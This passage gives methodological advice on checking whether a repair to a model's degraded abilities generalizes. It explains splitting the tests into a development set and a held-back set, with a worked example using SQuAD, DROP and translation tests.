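Before starting any repair, the developer should divide the tests into a development set, used to choose the remedy and its settings, and a held-back set, used only on the final candidate to check whether the repair works more widely. Holding back some questions from each benchmark can reveal a score that was due to luck, but not a repair that taught the model only that benchmark's format. The held-back set should therefore include different tests of the same abilities and tests of some abilities that the repair didn't target. If the developer uses SQuAD and French translation to choose the repair, the held-back set might contain DROP, German translation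 and a test of long documents.

The developer should also run the starting model and the unrepaired model on the held-back tests. Suppose the update lowered scores by 10 points on both sets of tests, and the repair recovers 9 points on the development tests but only 2 on the held-back ones. Most of the recovery is then limited to the tests the developer was watching. Once the developer changes the repair in response to that result, the held-back tests become development tests, and the next candidate repair needs new held-back tests.
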